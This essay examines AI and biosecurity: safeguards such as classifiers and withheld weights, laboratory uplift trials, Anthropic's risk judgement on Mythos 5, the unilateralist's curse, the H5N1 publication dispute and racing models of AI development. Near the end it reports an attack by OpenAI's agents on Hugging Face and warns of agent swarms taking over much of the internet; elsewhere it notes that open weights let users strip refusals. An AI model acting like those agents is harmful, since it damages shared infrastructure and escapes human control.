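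Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This protects against misuse even when nobody is monitoring users, because neither the model nor a classifier has to recognise a bad request. But it also makes the model less useful to people studying how to stop those viruses, and a capable model may still work out part of what was left out.

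Finally, a developer can withhold the weights, or trained parameters. Refusals, classifiers, account checks and bans become much less useful if users can get their own copy of the model. Keeping the weights private also means protecting them from theft. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

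The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop weapons, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. RAND recommends combining several, including restricted access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. An AI company can restrict access to its own model and look for misuse, but it does not sell the materials and cannot punish an attacker. Even a very careful developer relies on others for some of the protection.

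### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over misuse. Anyone with a copy can avoid the developer's classifiers and account bans, and can alter the model, including its tendency to refuse. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

Developers of open models still have some control over misuse. Publishing a model's weights does not give it knowledge it never learned, so careful choice of training data matters most for open models such as Evo 2. Developers can also test a model thoroughly and keep the weights private if the results are bad. They must do all of this before release, whereas Anthropic could rewrite Fable 5's classifiers two months after launch.

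There are still good reasons to release weights. University researchers can examine a model they can download, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a technology company. Open release also prevents a handful of firms from deciding who may use the technology. Its supporters add that another open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public. That argument is reasonable, but it does not justify releasing the first model with a given dangerous capability.

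The first release also weakens the safeguards of more cautious companies. A refusal protects nobody if the user can get the same help from a downloaded model. One user Anthropic caught, who was building military targeting software in China, was already running another model on an internal network alongside Anthropic's. Anthropic could close the account but couldn't stop the user from running the other model.

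### How much do AI models help?

All these precautions burden honest users, so it matters how much AI actually helps attackers. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning what someone can do with a model beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Tests on computers suggest that the uplift is large. Zhang found that novices with access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). However, these tests did not include laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

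In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff gave them safety training, some practice with AI models and a set of goals, but no instructions for the experiments. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what their developers would normally allow.

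AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, and AI users tended to get further through the steps of each task before they failed.

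Because so few people finished, the team later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the team had not planned it in advance.

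The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, so a real attacker would have faced further obstacles.

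How long the result will hold depends partly on why participants failed. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, even if they cannot replace hands-on practice.

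Novices may also learn to get more out of the models. On SecureBio's virology test, novices using AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, Hindustan Times reports. Zhang found that on other tests, too, models often did better alone than when novices used them.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the first, though it admits this is hard to be sure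 of. It concluded that the model had not crossed the second, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Its strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

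With only six teams, the ranking could partly reflect luck, and no team worked without the model for comparison. The model performed less well in other tests. In one, five teams used it to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model produced few original ideas and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying flaws in it. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory.

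This judgement may seem to conflict with the trial's result, but the two concern different people, models and kinds of work.

| | Trial by Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | A model released in June 2026 |
| People of most concern | Novices working alone | Well-resourced teams with expertise |
| Work tested | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Mostly planning, design and prediction |
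| Measure of success | Whether the experiment worked | Mostly expert ratings and computer-based scores |

A model that is poor at teaching an undergraduate laboratory work can still save an expert weeks, because the expert can spot a wrong answer and already knows how to do the experiment. Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more from Mythos 5. The difference in dates also matters, because Anthropic says that its 2025 models, including one from the family used in the trial, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

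Anthropic's position and the trial's findings come closest to conflict over Anthropic's first threshold, which concerns people much like the trial's participants. But Anthropic applies its precautions when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The trial tested whether AI measurably helped novices complete the core tasks and found no significant benefit, though AI did help with growing cells. A company can reasonably take precautions against a danger that nobody has demonstrated, especially when its newest model is a year ahead of those tested.

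Outside experts disagree about how worried to be. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that chatbots' net effect on biosecurity risk was still relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of the article on enikos.gr. That could change as models designed for biology improve, but there is much less evidence about those models. In early 2025, *Responsible AI in biotechnology* found no public report of anyone directly testing the misuse potential of AI tools for biological design.

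Anthropic's judgement also depends largely on tests that it ran or commissioned itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, recommends that the company develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. Anthropic also decides what to test, how to interpret the results and whether to release the model. Even an honest company could overestimate or underestimate the risks of its own model.

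### Is a developer responsible for foreseeable misuse?

One answer is that responsibility lies with the person who commits the crime. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that both common sense and the law usually treat a free and deliberate act as breaking the causal link between earlier conduct and later harm. If someone poisons a rival after reading a toxicology textbook, only the reader is guilty of murder. A developer might add that a determined attacker would have found another tool, and that scientists who had to answer for every possible misuse would give up valuable research.

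The law makes exceptions, however. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged some yachts. Britain's highest court held that the supervisors could owe the yachts' owners a duty of care, even though the offenders had chosen to do the damage, because anyone would expect careless supervision to lead to such damage. Responsibility can also be shared without excusing anyone, since an attacker may be fully guilty of murder while the developer is guilty of ignoring an obvious danger.

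AI companies do not hold their users in custody, so the comparison is imperfect. But they choose who gets access to their products and on what terms, and they earn money from providing them. If a small precaution would prevent a grave and likely harm, the fact that someone else would commit the crime seems a poor reason not to take it.

Much then depends on what counts as foreseeable. Warmbrod observes that nuclear weapons required metallurgy, but that early metallurgists probably did not suspect where their work would lead. But almost any biological finding could help somebody do harm, so an American advisory board reserved its category of greatest concern for research that people can reasonably expect, on current knowledge, to produce something directly misusable. By that standard, the drug researchers of 2022 could plausibly say they had not seen the danger, though others who built similar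 models after their study appeared could not. A frontier AI developer that has written a detailed assessment of how its model could help attackers has even less of an excuse.

In *Taking Due Care*, Frida Kuhlau and colleagues (2008) argue that scientists have a duty to prevent a harm only under certain conditions, including that the harm is reasonably foreseeable, that preventing it falls within their professional responsibilities and abilities, and that it would outweigh the benefits of the work. They conclude that no one can ask scientists to prevent bioterrorism, but that scientists should think about the harmful implications of their research, protect sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities that worry them.

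Under this approach, developers who can do more to prevent misuse have a greater duty to do so. The Alberta team could decide whether and how to publish but could not monitor its readers afterwards. An AI company that runs its own model can test it before release, watch for misuse and withdraw it, so it has more duties than the Alberta team and less excuse for neglecting them.

Open-weight developers can do very little about misuse once they have published a model, which makes them a harder case for any view that ties responsibility to control. It would be odd to blame them for failing to stop a particular user, but they gave up that control voluntarily, and excusing them for lacking it would reward developers for making themselves powerless. It is fairer to judge developers on the decision to publish, considering what they knew about the model, how thoroughly they had tested it for dangerous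 abilities, and whether the benefits of open release justified a risk they could not reverse.

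## What happens when many well-meaning developers decide separately?

Suppose five companies have equally capable AI models, and four of them think the models are too dangerous to publish. If the fifth disagrees and publishes its model, it has in effect decided for all of them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that when people decide separately whether to act, too many harmful actions result, even if everyone cares only about the common good. In one of their invented examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists want to keep quiet, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread. In a real case, Thomas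 Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the curse works

Let *V* be the true value of an action to the world, positive if the action does good overall and negative if it does harm. Each of *N* actors can take the action alone. None of them knows *V*, so each makes an estimate equal to *V* plus an error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Each actor takes the action if its own estimate is positive.

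Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the action is harmful, an actor holds back whenever its error is smaller than −*V*, which has probability *F*(−*V*). Because the errors are independent, all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose *V* = −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error. A single actor goes ahead by mistake 15.9% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 57.8%, and with ten it is 82.2%.

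Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the actors' estimates are right on average, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. With five actors, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, although the true value is −1. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

If the same five actors decided by majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of a harmful decision would fall to about 3.1%.

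The curse also depends on how obvious the harm is. If *V* were −3 and the errors stayed the same size, there would be only about a 0.7% chance that at least one of the five would act. Well-meaning people seldom do things that are plainly terrible. But estimates of rare catastrophes have large errors, so even a very harmful action can look worthwhile to somebody.

### Too many vetoes

The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one actor can block a project, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. Suppose a project is beneficial, with *V* = +1, but needs the approval of all five actors. It goes ahead only if all five estimates are positive, so somebody blocks it 57.8% of the time. If it needed ten approvals, that figure would rise to 82.2%.

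Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest disagreement about what a resolution would do. A mistaken veto can block something good, which matters for biotechnology and AI because an obvious response to the unilateralist's curse is to let more people object. That prevents some harmful projects but also stops some good ones, and nobody can identify the patients an abandoned drug would have cured. A majority vote limits both kinds of error, and would block the good project only about 3.1% of the time.

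### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" for people who want to serve the common good and could act, or block others, on their own. Under this principle, such people should become less willing to do either, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three ways to do this.

One option is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If people disagree because they know different things, talking may resolve the disagreement. But it takes time, and an actor may not know who else could act. In the HIV example, consulting widely would also reveal the secret.

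Actors who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. An actor's choice makes a difference only if all the others hold back, and their restraint is a sign that the actor is being too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each actor should be when the true values of possible actions vary about as much as the errors in the estimates. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The researchers doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, where the value of an action seldom comes as a single number.

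The remaining approach is to let the group decide while keeping one's own opinion, or in the paper's words to "comply in action, defy in thought". People might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the example above, it would reduce the chance of a mistake from 57.8% to 15.9%, although the group would have no protection against the tallest person's errors. A more practical model is the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, when biologists held off on experiments until they could decide together at Asilomar.

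Someone also has to decide who gets a vote. Limiting it to those able to act may bias the result, since some people will have chosen not to acquire the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A poll of companies that have built frontier AI models, for example, would leave out everyone who thought such models too dangerous to build, as well as the millions of people who might suffer the consequences. Following national law helps within a country, but it lets the most permissive country decide for the rest.

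### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to the papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak.

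A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the historical objection further by arguing that people who act alone already risk losing funding and promotion, and sometimes face lawsuits or prison. This challenges the assumption that people act whenever their estimate is positive. If social pressure kept them from acting until their estimate exceeded 1, the chance of a mistake among the five actors would fall from 57.8% to about 11%, and asking for still more caution could do more harm than good. The objection's strength varies by field. A scientist who publishes a startling result first is likely to win prizes for it, and Bostrom and his co-authors suspect that science now has little or no bias against acting alone.

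The essay's heroes include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who defied people with very different aims from their own. One commenter argues that Galileo and Ellsberg did too, since the Church had its own idea of the good and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the events described in them. If so, these cases are not evidence for or against a model of altruists who disagree about consequences.

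An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests another explanation of the historical record, that humanity may simply have been lucky. The outcomes of many separate gambles on science may have been correlated, so that together they amounted to one large bet that discovery would turn out well. That bet could have paid off even if it was unwise. This explanation is hard to test, but it makes past benefits weaker evidence about a technology that could cause a catastrophe of a new kind.

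A different objection, from game theory, is that rational actors would not follow the model's simple rule. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a version in which each actor sees a red or green light. Green means "go ahead", but it is right only 75% of the time. Suppose that five scientists each see such a light before deciding whether to publish a paper, that red is equally reliable, and that good and harmful papers are equally common. If everyone who sees green publishes, a harmful paper will come out 76% of the time.

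A scientist with a green light might reason that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean they all saw red. With one green light and four red ones, the chance that publication would do good is only 1 in 28, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, she can no longer infer what the others saw from their silence, and she might as well trust her own light again. They can avoid this problem if each scientist with a green light publishes only some of the time, about 43% in this case if a harmful paper does as much harm as a good one does good.

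| How the five scientists decide | Harmful paper comes out | Good paper stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own light | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Rational actors can therefore reduce the curse without talking to each other, but a vote works much better. Correcting for the curse independently also requires knowing why others have held back. An AI company may keep its weights private because it sells access to the model, in which case a rival can learn very little about danger from its restraint.

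The formula's assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A commenter on the forum essay imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so the majority view is one person's. If each pair of errors in the original example had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five actors would make the mistake would fall from 57.8% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority would vote for it would rise from 3.1% to about 11%. If all five made the same error, both figures would be 15.9%, as for a single actor. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse but also make voting a less effective remedy. This is a worry in AI, where companies hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests.

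Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but questions whether the first person to act usually determines the outcome. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find them. Entrepreneurs are often too optimistic about their own ideas, but the economy benefits from the few who are right. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, and he names three areas: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong to all three.

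His example of extreme harm is gain-of-function research on influenza. When critics challenged it, he writes, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews or on reviewers with similar priorities. Those methods were developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to expect them to handle the risk of a pandemic.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the curse can also combine with rivalry, when each AI developer hurries to be first because it trusts only itself to be safe.

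### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

The best-known argument over publishing such influenza research began in 2011. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Two teams funded by the NIH, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to find out whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. They created forms that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might behave in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

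In the United States, the scientists and the journals' editors made the final decision. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, could review the papers but not stop their publication, and an editor might disregard its advice. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, recall that in an earlier case, in 2005, the board approved a paper about reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

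This time the board objected. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) says it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as non-binding advice. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members later wrote that their recommendation was unanimous and unprecedented in the life sciences, and described the research as "well-intended". CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that the researchers behind the *Science* paper disagreed with the advice but sent in a revised version.

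In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the journals held back the papers. The World Health Organization then brought together 22 people, some of them directly involved in the research. They concluded that leaving out the details would not work, because nobody had a practical way to send the missing parts to everyone who needed them while keeping them secret, and knowledgeable scientists could probably work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

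The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's, and 12 to 6 to recommend publication of Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority explained in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New evidence also suggested the findings could help health officials monitor wild strains, and the majority feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper contained information that someone could misuse immediately, while its benefits would take longer to arrive. The US health secretary sided with the majority in April.

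Parts of this story match the model well. The people involved apparently meant to do good, but they disagreed about the value of publishing. Publication could not be undone, and a scientist and an editor who agreed to publish could have done so at any time, despite the board's unanimous objection.

The scientists and editors waited, shared information and published only after a majority of the board had come to support publication, so the curse does not explain why the papers appeared. The episode looks more like an example of two proposed remedies, deliberation and voting, although both worked only because the scientists and editors chose to cooperate.

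The board's change of mind also bears on the assumption that errors are independent. In the first review every member recommended holding back the details, but four months later most of them thought publication was safe. They may have changed their minds partly because the teams had revised the papers to clarify their results. But all the members had read the same manuscripts, and if the originals were misleading, they probably misled everyone in the same way. A unanimous vote is much less reassuring when the voters all rely on the same source of information.

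The authors were not neutral judges of the common good either. Evans and colleagues point out that scientists need publications to advance their careers and that publishers profit from publishing them. They add that scientists often lack the security expertise, and sometimes the classified information, needed to judge the risk of misuse. A researcher who overestimates the value of his own paper for these reasons is biased, unlike the developers in the model, whose errors are random.

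Fouchier also faced a real veto. The Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence to publish, because someone could misuse the research. He was prepared to defy the government, according to Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?*. It granted the licence in late April, according to KFF Health News' *Dutch Government Grants Export License Allowing Publication Of Controversial H5N1 Study* (2012), and *Science* published the paper in June. If the government had refused, one country could have blocked a paper that the board's majority, the American government and the WHO's meeting all wanted published. That would have been the mirror case, if they were right about the paper's value. Erasmus went to court over the licence requirement. A district court upheld it, according to Grant's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015,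 according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

Nobody knows the true value of *V* for these papers even now. There has been no known attack based on them, but this does not show that the risk was small, and it would be difficult to measure how much they have helped health officials.

The model may fit the decision to do the experiments better than the decision to publish them. By the time the board first met, the modified viruses existed and Fouchier had already announced his result. NSABB argued that scientists should look for such problems early in a project, before they have a manuscript. It expected laboratories around the world to consider similar experiments, and noted that no specific guidelines existed for weighing the risks and benefits of such influenza research. A laboratory with its own money could start one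 of these experiments without asking anybody, even if every other laboratory had decided against it.

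## What does competition do to good intentions?

A flu laboratory that decided against a dangerous experiment would also have had to accept that another laboratory might do it and publish first. The unilateralist's curse arises because developers disagree about which actions are harmful, but competition can lead to harm even when they agree. For example, all the companies in a market may skip six more months of testing even though each thinks it would be worthwhile.

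Competition leads well-meaning developers to skip safety tests because testing takes time. A company that spends six months on tests reaches the market six months later, and by then a rival that skipped them may have the customers, the investors and the best recruits. If the rushed product causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people with no stake in either company. The company that rushed keeps all the gains from releasing early but bears only part of the harm, because it cannot pay out more than it owns.

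Biologists and biotechnology firms face similar pressure. DNA makers that screen their orders can lose customers to rivals that do not, and scientists race each other to publish. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other laboratories to clone the rat gene for insulin. The new NIH Guidelines allowed such work only with carrier DNA that the NIH had certified, but the team used a carrier called pBR322 that was still awaiting certification, which it received soon afterwards. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that September that the researchers had destroyed the clones made with pBR322 and repeated the work with an approved carrier. They blamed confusion about the carrier's status, so haste may not be the whole explanation, but they could have lost the race by waiting a few months.

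### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when *μ* is small.

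Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

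*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

The other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weaker teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the safety of the leading team depends on its lead. A leader that is far ahead can afford full precautions, but one with a close rival cuts its safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

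| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information surprised the researchers. In their model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But when skill matters less and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if everyone knows everything and 56% if each team knows only its own capability.

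Adding teams generally increases the danger, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Low enmity is one way to represent good intentions in this model, since a team that only wants the technology to arrive safely should not mind who builds it. But good intentions can also increase enmity. A developer that honestly believes its rivals are careless, or that a dictatorship would abuse the technology, may think it very important to win.

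The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single prize, and every team chooses its precautions once. Real AI companies release one system after another and sell them at the same time as their rivals, so coming second is still worth a good deal. Also, nobody knows the value of *μ* for AI.

### A worked example with two firms

A smaller example, with invented numbers, separates how much a firm cares about disaster from what it expects its rival to do. Firms A and B are racing to launch the same product. The winner gains 10 if no disaster occurs, and the loser gains nothing. Each firm can be careful or fast. The chance of a disaster is 1% if the winner was careful and 10% if it was fast. If both firms make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90% of the time.

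Let *L* be the weight that each firm puts on a disaster, whichever firm causes it, measured in the same units as the prize. *L* might be low for a firm that counts only its own losses, and will be higher for one that also cares about the public.

Suppose A is fast and B is careful. A wins 90% of the time and avoids a disaster in 90% of those cases, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The chance that either firm causes a disaster is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% = 9.1%. The same method gives A's expected result in the other cases.

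| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4.95 − 0.01*L* | 0.99 − 0.091*L* |
| **A is fast** | 8.1 − 0.091*L* | 4.5 − 0.1*L* |

If B is careful, A does better by being careful too when 0.081*L* is more than 3.15, which means *L* is above about 39. If B is fast, A does better by being careful only when 0.009*L* is more than 3.51, which means *L* is above 390. The threshold is ten times higher because A's care achieves little against a fast rival. A would probably lose the race, and B would probably build the dangerous product anyway.

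When *L* is below about 39, both firms choose speed, whatever each expects the other to do. They would both do better if both were careful, even if neither cared about disasters, because a disaster also destroys the winner's prize. When *L* is above 390, both are careful whatever they expect. Between the two thresholds, each firm wants to be careful only if it expects the other to be.

The more a firm cares about avoiding disaster, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will be careful. With *L* = 100, A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 35% chance that B will be. With *L* = 50, it needs to be about 77% sure. Two firms with *L* = 100 could therefore both be careful, with a 1% chance of disaster, or both be fast, with a 10% chance, even though their values are the same in both cases.

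One indifferent firm is also enough to prevent the better outcome. If B's *L* is 20, B will always be fast, and A will be fast too if its *L* is 100. If A were exceptionally conscientious, with an *L* above 390, it would stay careful, but the chance of disaster would still be 9.1%. Good intentions can make the outcome depend on whether the firms trust each other, but they don't give either firm a reason to do so.

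### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had seemed willing to be careful whatever its rivals did. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which based the required safeguards on its models' abilities, and it promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page on the company's website, describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models.

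When Anthropic rewrote its AI safety restrictions, it dropped its original pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause for that reason if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The two-firm example supports part of this argument, since care by one firm alone reduces the chance of disaster only slightly, from 10% to 9.1%. But that is still a reduction, so for a lone pause to make things worse, the company that pauses would have to lose something else of value, such as its safety research or its influence over other firms. Anthropic believes it would, but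 an outsider cannot easily check this, and any company in its position would find the belief convenient.

Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead may seldom apply. Amodei has said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that is hostile to him. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant. A firm with a large lead gives up the least by pausing, so the pledge no longer applies when keeping it would be hardest.

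In the terms of the example, Anthropic moved from promising to be careful whatever the circumstances to behaving like a firm with an *L* between 39 and 390. That may honestly describe its position. But when rivals are fast, such a firm acts just like one with an *L* of 20, so the public and its competitors can't tell from its conduct which it is. An unconditional pledge, if they had believed it, would at least have given them a reason to expect care.

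### The developers' calls for binding rules

By autumn 2026, the largest American developers were saying that they could not solve this problem voluntarily. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, could make the risks of AI worse, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

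He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

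Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. In his view, current models provide a lot of useful evidence, and even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

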